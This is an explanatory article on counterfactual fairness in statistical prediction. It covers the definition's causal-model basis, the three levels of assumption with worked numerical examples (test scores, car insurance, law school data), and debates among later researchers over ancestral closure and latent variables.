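# The three levels of counterfactual fairness: how they work and how they compare with simpler methods

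## What does counterfactual fairness require of a prediction?

Counterfactual fairness is a test of whether a statistical model's predictions treat people fairly. Lenders, courts and universities use such models, and they may worry that the predictions depend on race, sex or another characteristic that ought not to matter. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Nobody can observe that alternative case, so anyone who applies the test needs a theory of how the characteristic affects the rest of a person's record. The researchers took theirs from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

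The notation has five symbols. A is the protected attribute, such as race or sex. X is the other observed features, such as test scores and grades. U is the latent variables, which are unmeasured causes of those features. Y is the outcome to predict, such as a student's average grade in the first year of law school, and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the predictor, the model's estimate of Y. The definition takes A as given, and people have to make the value judgement about which attributes deserve protection beforehand.

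Kusner and colleagues allow for an outcome Y that itself carries past bias, so the prediction Ŷ should not always aim to match it. The modeller can choose Ŷ but cannot change Y, at least not soon. One of their examples is a city that wants to predict crime but has only arrest records. Districts with more police produce more arrests, so a resident without a record may never have been caught. In another example, about loans, prejudiced employers turn away members of one group, and the people they turn away then default more often. A model that predicted every default perfectly would pass the effect of that prejudice on to the applicants.

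### Four older criteria

The simplest alternative is fairness through unawareness, which leaves the protected attribute A out of the inputs and changes nothing else. It rarely works, because other features reveal the attribute. For example, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that a home address often predicts race fairly well.

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every protected group, or P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1) for two groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. A lender could meet the requirement by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the distribution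 of true outcomes differs between groups.

Hardt and his co-authors preferred equality of opportunity, which compares only people with the good outcome and requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1). For example, among people who would repay a loan, each group should have the same chance of getting one. A perfect predictor always meets this condition, which is an advantage if Y is trustworthy but a weakness if Y is an unreliable measure, such as an arrest record.

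*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar predictions. A metric designed for the task measures how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply this metric. Loftus and colleagues argue in reply that this replaces the problem of defining fairness with that of defining a fair metric.

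Demographic parity and equality of opportunity depend only on the joint statistics of A, Y and Ŷ. Hardt and colleagues showed that these statistics can be identical in two situations that most people would judge differently, so neither criterion can distinguish them. Loftus and colleagues use graduate admissions at Berkeley to show why causes matter. In autumn 1973 the university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Individual departments admitted men and women at about the same rate, but more of the women had applied to the most selective departments. Whether the gap was unfair depends on why more of them applied there, which cannot be determined from admission rates.

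### Causal models and the three steps of inference

Kusner and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's form of causal model, which consists of latent variables, observed variables and a set of functions. Each observed variable has one function, called its structural equation, which gives its value from its direct causes. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effects produces a graph, and the descendants of A are the variables that can be reached from A by following the arrows. The equations work in one direction only, so changing an effect leaves its causes as they were. To model an intervention on a variable, one replaces its equation with a fixed value, much as an experimenter assigns a treatment regardless of what the patient would have chosen.

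Take a university applicant with a single test score. Let A be 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and let the structural equation for the score be

X = −0.5A + U

where U is everything else that goes into the score and is independent of A. Membership of the group costs half a point. This applicant has A = 1 and a score of X = 0.5. What would the score have been with A = 0? The calculation takes three steps:

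1. **Abduction.** Use the evidence about the person to work out the latent variable. Here 0.5 = −0.5 × 1 + U, so U = 1.0.
2. **Action.** Set A to the hypothetical value, 0.
3. **Prediction.** Run the equation again with the new A and the old U. The counterfactual score is −0.5 × 0 + 1.0 = 1.0.

The same steps can also be used to audit an existing model. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tax authority that predicts fraud from income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The assumed equation gives locals an income 0.2 higher than immigrants, so Bob's income would have been 0.7 if he had been an immigrant. The model is counterfactually fair to Bob if it assigns the same probability of fraud at both incomes.

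In these two examples, the evidence determines U exactly, but often it does not. If luck on the day also affected the applicant's score, A and X would be consistent with a range of values for U, some more likely than others. Abduction would then give a probability distribution for U, and the prediction step would use it to compute a distribution for the counterfactual score.

The counterfactual score is correct only if the structural equation is. An example from *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) can be applied to the applicant. Suppose the true equation is X = U for people with A = 0 and X = −0.5 − U for people with A = 1. If U is distributed symmetrically around zero, this model produces the same distribution of scores in each group as the original one, so the two could not be distinguished using any data set of scores and groups. But abduction now gives U = −1.0,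 and the counterfactual score is −1.0 instead of 1.0. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are mostly unfalsifiable, even with experimental data, and recommend treating any that survive testing as provisional conjectures.

### The definition

Definition 5 of the 2017 paper, in the slightly lighter notation of Loftus and colleagues, is the following condition:

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

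The condition must hold for every possible prediction y, every combination of x and a, and every other value a′ of the attribute. Ŷ(a′, U) is the prediction the person would receive if A were set to a′ while U stayed the same. For a person with attribute a and features x, the distribution of predictions must not change when we set the attribute to another value and update the features it affects.

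The left side is just the person's actual prediction, because setting A to the value it already has changes nothing, as in the walk-through in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022). To the right of the bar, A is evidence about the person, needed for abduction, and it keeps its real value on both sides of the equation, while inside Ŷ(·, U) it is the value being varied. According to Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, the team chose this form partly to make clear that a modeller may, and should, use A and X to learn about U.

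Three candidate predictors for the applicant show how the definition works:

| Predictor | Actual case (A = 1, X = 0.5) | Counterfactual case (A = 0, X = 1.0) | Counterfactually fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ŷ = X | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Ŷ = X + 0.5A | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Ŷ = 0.7 for everyone | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |

The predictor that ignores A fails because the score X already includes a half-point penalty for group membership, which can't be removed without knowing the group. A predictor that uses A can remove the penalty by computing X + 0.5A, which equals U, so it passes.

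Kusner and colleagues make the same point with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges members of that race. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression of accidents on both colour and race gives race a coefficient that exactly cancels its effect on colour, and the predictions depend only on aggressiveness. This works only if race has no influence on accidents. When the protected attribute does affect the outcome, ordinary regression includes that effect in its predictions, and the predictor is no longer fair.

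The constant predictor in the last row is useless but passes, because counterfactual fairness limits the information a prediction may use and does not require accuracy. Silva notes that flipping a coin would also satisfy it. The modeller still has to look for the most accurate predictor among the fair ones. In the applicant's case, X + 0.5A has the same distribution in both groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that this is not a coincidence, but Silva disputes their argument.

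### One person in two worlds, or two people with the same score

Counterfactual fairness differs from comparing the predictions for two people who have the same features but different values of A. That comparison is a natural way to check for bias, but the two methods can give different results.

Among people with a score of 0.5, those with A = 1 have U = 1.0, like the applicant, and those with A = 0 have U = 0.5, since nothing lowered their score. The fair predictor, X + 0.5A, gives 1.0 to the first group and 0.5 to the second. A critic who compares people with the same score will find a half-point gap in favour of the disadvantaged group and may well call it discrimination. The gap would also count as unfair under an individual-fairness metric based on raw scores.

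The supplement to the 2017 paper works through a case of this kind and explains the gap. Comparing predictions at a fixed score means comparing different people, who have the same X but different values of U. This cannot show how A affects any one of them, because no single applicant would score 0.5 in both worlds. Kusner and colleagues call their definition individual-level because it compares the same person's predictions across the two worlds, and here those predictions are equal. This does not fully answer the critic, since the algebra cannot resolve a moral disagreement with someone who thinks equal scores should earn equal treatment, whatever lies behind them.

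A requirement on the average prediction can miss unfairness to individuals. One could require only that the average be the same whether everybody's attribute A is set to 1 or to 0. Loftus and colleagues construct a case that meets this requirement even though every individual's prediction changes with A. Half the population has U = 1 and receives a prediction equal to A, and the other half has U = 0 and receives 1 − A. Setting A to 1 for everyone gives the first half a favourable prediction, and setting it to 0 gives the second half one instead, so the average stays the same.

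Working at the level of individuals requires more assumptions. An experimenter who could randomise A would learn its average effect, but nobody ever observes the same person under both values of A. For this reason, the definition captures fairness to individuals only under certain assumptions, according to *Capuchin* (2019), a paper on repairing biased databases.

### The same distribution, or the same prediction?

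Definition 5 compares distributions. A stricter version, which Kusner and colleagues discuss in their supplement and set aside, would demand that the two predictions themselves be equal with probability one:

P(Ŷ(a, U) = Ŷ(a′, U) | X = x, A = a) = 1

Definition 5 and the strict version are equivalent for a model that computes a single number from A and X. Once we know A and X, the actual prediction is a fixed number, so the counterfactual prediction can match its distribution only by being that same number. The two versions can differ when the predictor itself is random. Suppose a model predicts U plus a small random error, drawn separately in each world. The applicant's prediction then follows the same bell curve around 1.0 whether A is 1 or 0, so Definition 5 holds. But the two draws will almost never be exactly equal, so the strict version fails. Kusner and colleagues thought it unclear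 whether such noise would be unfair.

Plečko and Bareinboim find the original wording ambiguous on this point. They argue that if U denotes one specific person, nothing is random and the probabilities in the formula are redundant. If it does not, the condition only constrains an average over everyone who shares the same x and a, and differences between those people could cancel out. Silva answers that U is a random variable, so the distributional reading was always intended, and that the cases it lets through are of no practical use. Both sides seem partly right to me, because the gap between the two readings is real but narrow. The flipping predictions in the example from Loftus and colleagues would satisfy Definition 5 if A and X carried no information about a person's U.

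This is partly right, because a human decision-maker acting on unrecorded information could produce such flips, but a model built only from A and X could not.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) needs the distributional version. It infers a student's underlying ability from the record, changes the attribute, and then draws a new record for a student of that ability. The new record includes fresh noise, such as a distracting neighbour during homework, so two such records would differ even if the attribute stayed the same. Only their distributions can sensibly be compared.

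### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues list three ways to build a predictor that meets the definition, in order of how much the modeller has to assume:

- **Level 1:** predict only from observed features that are not descendants of A, which requires a partial causal ordering of the variables and nothing more.
- **Level 2:** postulate latent variables that influence the observed features without fully determining them, infer their probable values from A and X, and predict from those.
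- **Level 3:** postulate a fully deterministic model, such as the equation for the applicant's score, and predict from the residuals, the part of each feature that the protected attribute does not explain.

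## Level 1: when is it enough to use only features the protected attribute does not affect?

The simplest way to build a counterfactually fair predictor is to drop the protected attribute A and every feature it affects, then train an ordinary model on the rest. Kusner and colleagues justify this with Lemma 1, which shows that a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if it is a function of the non-descendants of A.

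The proof applies the three steps of counterfactual inference to any feature W that is not a descendant of A, such as a university applicant's age when A is race. Abduction gives the actual and counterfactual cases the same latent variables U, and action changes only A. In the prediction step, W depends on its direct causes, which depend on their own causes, and so on back to the latent variables. A cannot be in that chain, because W would then be a descendant of A, so W has the same distribution in both cases.

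Any prediction computed from W, or from several such features, therefore also has the same distribution. This is true whether the formula is a simple average or a neural network. It is true even if the outcome Y in the training data carries past bias, since training only chooses the formula.

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the test-score example, X + 0.5A is fair without meeting it, because the 0.5A term cancels the penalty. But this requires knowing the size of the penalty, and Kusner and colleagues warn that the effects of A will not cancel in general. The lemma also covers latent variables, which no observed variable causes, so Levels 2 and 3 rely on it too.

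### What the modeller has to know

Level 1 requires a partial causal ordering, which means the modeller must know whether A affects each feature, directly or through other variables. The modeller does not need to know the strength of the effect, the form of the equation, or how the remaining features affect one another.

In the test-score example, two causal models fitted the same data equally well but gave the applicant different counterfactual scores. A Level 1 predictor avoids this serious difficulty because it leaves out the score under either model, so nobody has to choose between them.

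The ordering can be uncertain, though. Causal discovery algorithms try to learn the graph from data, but they usually find a set of graphs that fit the data equally well and differ in the direction of some arrows. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to apply Level 1 in this situation. A feature is a definite descendant of A if it is a descendant in every graph in the set, a definite non-descendant if it is a descendant in none, and a possible descendant otherwise. The paper's cautious predictor, Fair, uses only the definite non-descendants. A second version, FairRelax, adds the possible descendants, which gives it more information but may make it unfair.

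The uncertainty disappears if nothing else in the graph causes A. Zuo and colleagues prove that every feature is then either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant of A, so the modeller can select the same features as if the whole graph were known. The condition is plausible when A is sex, because education and salary cannot cause it. *Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge* (2024) presents a method that reduces the work further by learning only the part of the graph around A.

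Learning the ordering from data requires additional assumptions. Zuo and colleagues had to assume that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, and that the way people entered the data set did not distort the relationships between variables. A modeller who already knows the ordering from other evidence can apply Lemma 1 without either assumption.

### How much is left to predict from

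Kusner and colleagues expected that in many problems, demographic attributes would leave few, if any, observed features unaffected. Race and sex are fixed at birth or before, and almost everything in a person's record comes later. If a society treats groups differently, that treatment may affect schooling, income, address and employment alike. In the law school data of their 2017 paper, they found no feature they could use. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) repeats the warning that the approach may be impractical when every feature is a descendant of A.

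Zuo and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in two settings. In the first, they generated random causal graphs with 10 variables and 20 arrows, simulated data from them with linear equations, and picked one variable as A and another as Y. In the second, they predicted the mathematics grades of 395 secondary school students, with sex as the protected attribute. They compared their predictors with a Full model, which uses every feature, and an Unaware model, which leaves out only A. Unfairness in the table is the average absolute difference between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions.

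| Predictor | Unfairness, simulated data | RMSE, simulated data | Unfairness, student data | RMSE, student data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 3.490 |
| Unaware | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.250 | 3.482 |
| FairRelax | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.000 | 3.509 |
| Fair | 0.000 | 1.137 | 0.000 | 3.509 |

On the simulated data, Fair's error was more than 80% higher than the Full model's. Most of the increase came from excluding the descendants of A, since a predictor given the true graph and using every true non-descendant still had an RMSE of 1.065. These errors are averages, and results varied a lot between graphs. In about 10 of every 100 random graphs, almost every variable was a descendant of A, so Level 1 had almost no features to use.

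Predicting the students' grades fairly barely increased the error. In the learned graph, sex had only four descendants: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out with friends and study time. The Fair model could use all the other features, and its error was about 0.5% above the Full model's, a difference far smaller than the variation between test sets.

This is the best case for Level 1, but it depends heavily on the learned graph. With only 395 students, an algorithm could easily miss a weak effect of sex on some other feature. The unfairness score would not reveal the mistake, because Zuo and colleagues also had to generate the counterfactual students from a causal model. The zeros in the student columns follow from the choice of features, so they are not independent evidence that the predictions are fair.

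### Why leaving out the attribute is not enough

Level 1 and fairness through unawareness both leave A out of the inputs, but Level 1 also removes the features that A affects. The two select the same inputs only when A affects none of the features.

Putting numbers into the car insurance example of Kusner and colleagues shows how much this matters. Let A be race, coded 0 or 1 with equal odds, and let U be aggressiveness, with mean 0 and variance 1. X is a score for how strongly a driver prefers red cars, and Y is the driver's accident rate relative to the average. Suppose that

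X = 2A + U and Y = U

so race affects the choice of car but has no effect on accidents. An insurer that follows unawareness regresses Y on X alone. The slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 1, the variance of U. The variance of A is 0.25, so the variance of X is 2² × 0.25 + 1 = 2, and the slope is 0.5. Changing a driver's race from 0 to 1 raises X by 2, which raises the predicted accident rate by 1.0.

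The regression does this because its only input is X, which does not show why a driver likes red cars. Half of the variation in X comes from aggressiveness and half from race, and the regression has to treat both halves alike.

If the insurer includes race, the regression predicts X − 2A, which equals U and does not change when race changes. Level 1 has no usable feature because X is a descendant of A, so it can only predict the average for everyone. The following table compares these predictors for a driver of average aggressiveness with A = 1.

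| Predictor | Formula | Actual case (A = 1, X = 2) | Counterfactual case (A = 0, X = 0) | RMSE over all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | 0.5X − 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| Level 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Regression on X and A | X − 2A | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Of the three, only unawareness fails the test. Level 1 and the regression on X and A both pass, but Level 1 uses none of the information in X, while the regression predicts perfectly. Silva points out that the regression uses race only indirectly, to work out U.

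Rosenblatt and Witter used unawareness as a stand-in for Level 1 in a later benchmark. This choice is odd because the two approaches behave so differently, and Silva objects that they are diametrically opposed.

### Why including the attribute is no general cure

The regression on X and A was fair because race had no effect on accidents. Suppose instead that it has a direct effect of size c:

Y = U + cA

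X and A together still determine Y exactly, so the regression predicts X + (c − 2)A, which equals U + cA. Changing A from 0 to 1 now changes the prediction by c, so the predictor is unfair by the definition. When c = 2, the coefficient on A is zero, so the regression that includes race gives the same predictions as X alone.

Kusner and colleagues describe such a case in their supplement. A university wants to predict its students' success after graduation, and gender affects both their academic record and their later success through discrimination. The supplement's regression formula has an algebra mistake in the coefficient on U, but the conclusion that the predictor is unfair is correct.

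An indirect effect causes the same problem. In the supplement's policing example, race affects which neighbourhood people live in, and the neighbourhood affects how likely they are to be arrested. A regression of arrests on race and neighbourhood includes race's indirect effect in its predictions.

A fair predictor for Y = U + cA would use U = X − 2A and leave out the term cA. We can no longer get the number 2 from the regression, so it has to come from a causal model of X. Level 1 doesn't include such a model, so we can only discard X.

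### May a predictor use the causes of the protected attribute?

Under Lemma 1, a predictor can use any feature that A does not affect, including the causes of A. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a mother's race, which is a cause of her child's race. Changing the child's race in the model does not change the mother's race, so a predictor based on the mother's race is counterfactually fair if the child's race is the only protected attribute.

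Counterfactually fair predictions can still differ on average between races. Suppose race has two equally common values, mother and child have the same race 90% of the time, and the child's race has a direct effect of 1 on Y. A regression of Y on the mother's race alone has a slope of 0.8, because the mother's race is a good guide to the child's. The average prediction then differs by 0.64 between children of the two races. Yet changing only a child's race would not change that child's prediction, so every prediction is counterfactually fair.

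Kusner and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 paper that the definition permits this. They argue that if the result seems counterintuitive, the problem is the choice of protected attributes, and the mother's race should be protected too. They add that "typically we should expect" the protected set to be closed under ancestral relationships, meaning that it contains every cause of its members in the graph. Once the set includes the mother's race, the test varies it as well, and the predictor fails the test.

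Several later researchers took closure to be part of the definition. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, call it "an explicit requirement" because one could otherwise discriminate by the causes of a protected attribute. Their version is stronger than the one in the 2017 text because it rules out any unobserved cause that a protected attribute shares with another variable. Under their version, every non-descendant of A is statistically independent of A, so a Level 1 predictor would automatically satisfy demographic parity.

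In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim read the 2017 text the same way and object that the requirement is unrealistic. China's one-child policy, for instance, mainly affected urban areas and shifted the sex ratio towards males, so sex and location can be correlated even if the analyst does not treat either as a cause of the other. They also tested two data sets that fairness researchers often use. Race was correlated with age and sex in COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, and sex was correlated with age and race in Adult, which contains census records. In both cases, Level 1 would permit the use of age if A does not affect it, but the average prediction could then differ between groups.

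Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, replied in 2024 that closure "was never a fundamental property of counterfactual fairness". The paragraph came out of a discussion with reviewers at a machine learning conference, and he takes responsibility for presenting it confusingly. Its heading was "Ancestral closure of protected attributes", and he now thinks he should have used the heading to state that predictors may use the ancestors of A. The example was meant to show why a modeller might reconsider which attributes to protect after drawing the causal graph. Silva says that if leaving an ancestor unprotected does not seem counterintuitive, the modeller can leave it out of A.

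The original text supports Silva, since neither Definition 5 nor the proof of Lemma 1 mentions closure. But the critics had a good reason to want closure. Without a rule like it, a predictor can pass the test while relying on a close substitute for race, and only the modeller's choice of protected attributes prevents this. Zuo and colleagues take a middle position. They expect closure to hold in most cases and use it to justify their assumption that nothing else in the graph causes A.

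## Level 2: how can a predictor use causes that nobody has measured?

If the protected attribute affects every observed feature, a Level 1 predictor can only give everyone the same prediction. At Level 2, Kusner and colleagues assume that the features also have unmeasured causes that the attribute does not affect, such as a student's knowledge. The modeller can infer the probable values of these latent variables from a person's record and use them to make the prediction. Lemma 1 then applies because the latent variables are not descendants of A.

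The modeller has to choose the latent variables and specify how the probability distribution of each feature depends on them. Two students of the same race and sex with the same knowledge can still get different test scores, and the modeller does not have to explain why.

### The FairLearning algorithm

The 2017 paper presents an algorithm for this, FairLearning. Its inputs are a training set, with A, X and Y for each person, and a causal model M. There are four steps:

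1. For each person in the training set, draw m values of U from P(U | x, a), the distribution that abduction gives under M for someone with those features and that attribute.
2. Replace the person's row in the data with m copies, each with one of the draws added. If a student has an outcome of 0.6 and the draws are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.4, the student now has three rows, all with the outcome 0.6.
3. Fit a predictor g(U, W) to the enlarged data set by minimising the total prediction error, where W is any observed non-descendants of A. The predictor can be a regression, a neural network or anything else with adjustable parameters.
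4. For a new person, average g over that person's own distribution of U and report the result, E[g(U, W) | x, a].

When there is no formula for the distribution of U, the draws can come from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that move step by step through the possible values and visit each roughly in proportion to its probability.

The first step leaves out Y. The paper's supplement explains that a modeller can use Y to learn the causal model but not to infer a particular person's U, because Y is unknown at prediction time. A law school applicant, for example, has no first-year grades yet. If the training draws of U relied on those grades, the predictor would be trained on better estimates of U than it will have for applicants.

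### A worked example with two scores

The test-score example needs only small changes to become a Level 2 model. Suppose an applicant has two scores, and both depend on knowledge K:

Score 1 = −0.5A + K + noise

Score 2 = −0.5A + K + noise

K is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and is independent of A. The two noise terms also have variance 1 and are independent of everything else.

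An applicant with A = 1 has scores of 0.5 and 1.0. Adding back the half-point penalty gives 1.0 and 1.5, each an estimate of K with an error variance of 1. The prior acts like a third estimate, with value 0 and the same variance, so the posterior mean is the average of the three, (0 + 1.0 + 1.5) / 3 ≈ 0.83. The posterior variance is 1/3.

For an applicant with the same scores but A = 0, there is no penalty to add back. The posterior mean is (0 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.50, and the variance is again 1/3.

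The inference of K uses A, even though the predictor g does not take A as an input, because the same scores are evidence of greater knowledge in someone who had to overcome a penalty. An inference that ignored A would give both applicants the same estimate, somewhere between 0.50 and 0.83, which would be too low for the applicant who faced the penalty and too high for the other. The estimates differ by 0.33 rather than the full half-point because the scores are noisy, so the calculation pulls both estimates towards the average of 0.

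An earlier method by Louizos and co-authors, the variational fair autoencoder, reduces this difference by adding a penalty during training so that people with the same X get nearly the same distribution of U whatever their A. Kusner and colleagues argue that matching these distributions is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. In the example, matching them would bring the half-point penalty back into the predictions. The model only requires K to be independent of A across the whole population, and the estimates are also independent of A. Substituting the equations for the scores into the posterior mean gives (2K + the two noise terms) / 3, which does not contain A.

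### The law school model

In the law school data, the observed features are grade-point average before law school (GPA) and the entrance exam score (LSAT). The outcome is the first-year average (FYA). Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex bias all three, so they postulated knowledge as a common cause:

K ~ Normal(0, 1)

GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S))

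FYA ~ Normal(k₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

R is race and S is sex. The weights k, r and s are estimated from the data, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is the spread of GPA around its expected value. The Poisson distribution is a standard choice for counts. Its mean must be positive, and the exponential function ensures this. The exponential also means that race and sex multiply the expected LSAT score instead of adding to it.

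The equation for FYA includes race and sex, so the model allows for bias in the outcome itself. The predictor, Fair K, leaves out race and sex and uses only K.

The team fitted the model in Stan, a programming language for probabilistic models. Ball (2018) replicated the work in a Cambridge master's thesis, *Fairness in Machine Learning with Causal Reasoning*, which gives more detail. He put standard normal priors on the weights and ran MCMC for 1,000 iterations, with the first 500 as warm-up. He then fixed each weight at its posterior mean and ran a second Stan model to infer K for every student in the training and test sets. Finally, he fitted an ordinary linear regression of FYA on each student's average K.

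Ball's last step differs from FairLearning, which trains on individual draws of K, and the difference can affect the predictions. Suppose the outcome in the two-score example is K plus some noise. Draws of K have variance 1 across the population, while the posterior means have variance 2/3. The extra variation in the draws is unrelated to the outcome, so a regression on the draws has a slope of 2/3 and predicts 0.56 for the applicant with A = 1. A regression on the posterior means has a slope of 1 and predicts 0.83. The mean squared error in estimating K is 0.41 for the draws and 0.33 for the means. With a linear predictor, averaging the predictions is the same as predicting from the average, so using the means improves accuracy without weakening the fairness argument.

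### What Level 2 costs

Level 2 requires much more domain knowledge than Level 1. Rosenblatt and Witter point out that an expert has to establish the direction of each causal relationship and the family of distributions that generates each variable. A conference reviewer of the 2017 paper asked what assumptions FairLearning needs to perform well. In response, the supplement justifies such algorithms "in the population sense". It treats checking the causal model as a separate task with its own literature, so FairLearning offers no protection against a bad model.

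Inferring K can also take a lot of computation, though this is a smaller problem. Simple arithmetic was enough for the two scores because every distribution was normal. The Poisson equation rules out such a simple calculation, and K must be inferred separately for each of the 21,790 students. *Fair Machine Learning Using Causal Inference*, a public replication of the law school study, used importance sampling, which draws candidate values of K and weights them by how well they fit the data. The sampling took more than 45 hours.

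Later methods replace MCMC with a faster approximation. Because the exact posterior is generally intractable, *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) fits a simpler distribution as close to it as possible. It also learns the latent variables and the predictor together, whereas FairLearning learns them one after the other. According to *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (2020), standard training with this kind of approximation leaves U too dependent on A, so the paper uses adversarial training to reduce that dependence.

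Level 2 also loses information, because K is only partly known. Two scores reduce the variance of K from 1 to 1/3, and n equally noisy scores would reduce it to 1/(n + 1), so it would take nine scores to reach 0.1. A larger training set gives better estimates of the weights but adds no information about any one applicant's K. The law school model has only two scores per applicant, GPA and LSAT.

Some information would be lost even if K were known exactly. In the two-score example, scores of 0.5 and 1.0 give the same estimate of K as scores of 1.0 and 0.5. If one test measures a skill that matters more in law school, a predictor built on K cannot use that fact. Ball makes a similar point about the law school data, where a single K stands in for several latent variables. He describes K as a noisy estimate of the residuals that Level 3 uses, and adding it to a predictor that already had those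 residuals did not improve accuracy. In the original study, too, Fair K had a larger error than Fair Add.

### Does the reported prediction stay the same?

A predictor defined on K is counterfactually fair by construction, but FairLearning outputs an average of g(K), which it computes from A and X. An auditor might create a counterfactual record for the applicant and compare its average with the original. The result depends on how the auditor handles the noise when creating that record.

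The applicant with A = 1 and scores of 0.5 and 1.0 has a posterior mean of 0.83. If the noise stays the same, setting A to 0 raises the scores to 1.0 and 1.5. The posterior mean is then (0 + 1.0 + 1.5) / 3, which is still 0.83.

If the auditor draws a value of K from the applicant's posterior and generates two new scores with fresh noise, the recomputed posterior mean will vary from draw to draw, with an average of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.61. The average is lower than the original posterior mean because the noise in the applicant's original scores was probably slightly positive, while the fresh noise averages zero.

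This looks like unfairness, but A does not cause it. If the auditor left A at 1 and drew fresh noise anyway, the recomputed values would have exactly the same average and spread. A sound audit either keeps the noise fixed or redraws it on both sides of the comparison.

It is not always possible to hold a student's luck fixed at Level 2. Suppose the model expects an LSAT score of 35 from a student who actually scored 38, and changing the student's race would raise the expected score to 37. The counterfactual score could be 40 if luck adds the same three points, or slightly more if luck scales with the expected score. A Poisson distribution does not determine which is right, but Fair K does not need the answer because its inference uses only the student's real record.

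Ball tested what happens when the noise does stay fixed. He fitted a Level 3 model to the law school data and used it to generate matched actual and counterfactual records for equal numbers of black and white students. He then fitted the Level 2 model to the actual records and inferred K from both sets. His measure of unfairness divides the total change in the predictions by the total change in the outcomes. It was 0.013 for the Level 2 predictor and 0.005 for a Level 3 predictor, compared with 0.839 for fairness through unawareness. The Level 2 predictions barely changed, even though the data came from a model with separate error terms and no K. Ball suggests that the two models' shared overall structure helped.

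### Could a simpler calculation replace the model?

A reviewer of the paper by Kusner and colleagues also asked whether the Bayesian method is necessary. The reviewer proposed using regression to remove the effects of race and sex from the three law school scores, then taking the first principal component of the residuals as knowledge. This component is the weighted sum of the residuals that varies most from person to person.

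In the two-score example, a linear regression gives the same predictions whether it uses the shortcut or the posterior mean. Each residual is K plus noise, and the two residuals have the same variance, so the first principal component and the posterior mean both weight them equally.

The two methods weight the scores differently when one score is noisier than the other. Suppose the noise in the second score has variance 4 instead of 1. The posterior mean then puts most of the weight on the first score, which measures K better, while the principal component puts most of it on the second, because the extra noise makes that score vary more. Standardising the residuals beforehand helps, but does not fully solve the problem.

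| Method | Weight on the precise score ÷ weight on the noisy score | Share of the variance in K explained |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 4.0 | 56% |
| First principal component | 0.3 | 29% |
| First principal component, standardised residuals | 1.6 | 51% |

The reviewer's list of scores also has a practical problem. It included FYA, which applicants do not have, so the component would have to come from GPA and LSAT alone.

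The shortcut is easier to compute, but it still relies on causal assumptions. Subtracting a group average treats race as shifting everyone's score by the same amount, which is the kind of deterministic model that Level 3 uses. A modeller who accepts that assumption could give the predictor both residuals and let the regression choose the weights, and would have little reason to combine them into one number first. The reviewer was right that the law school model is close to a much simpler method. Level 2 is more useful when the scores differ in reliability or when an additive model fits them badly.

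### Is K really knowledge?

In the equations, K is whatever makes GPA, LSAT and FYA rise and fall together among students of the same race and sex. That could be knowledge, but it could also be family income, private tutoring or good health.

Suppose better schools raise all three scores, and race affects which schools students attend. The race terms in the model account for the average difference in school quality between races, but K still includes differences in school quality among students of the same race. The predictor then predicts a better outcome for a student who went to a better school than others of the same race. The predictor may still be counterfactually fair under the model, but K is not measuring what its name suggests.

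Reification means treating a mathematical construct as a real thing. Silva calls it a very common mistake in this literature, and one he has made himself. He says that interpretations of latent variables are in general "for didactic motivation only", though they can be useful at Level 2 if the modeller states explicitly how the observed features measure the latent variable. The law school model meets this condition, but its equations would be the same if K stood for family income. Silva also sees reification in Rosenblatt and Witter's Theorem 4, which treats an existing prediction as an estimate of a latent variable.

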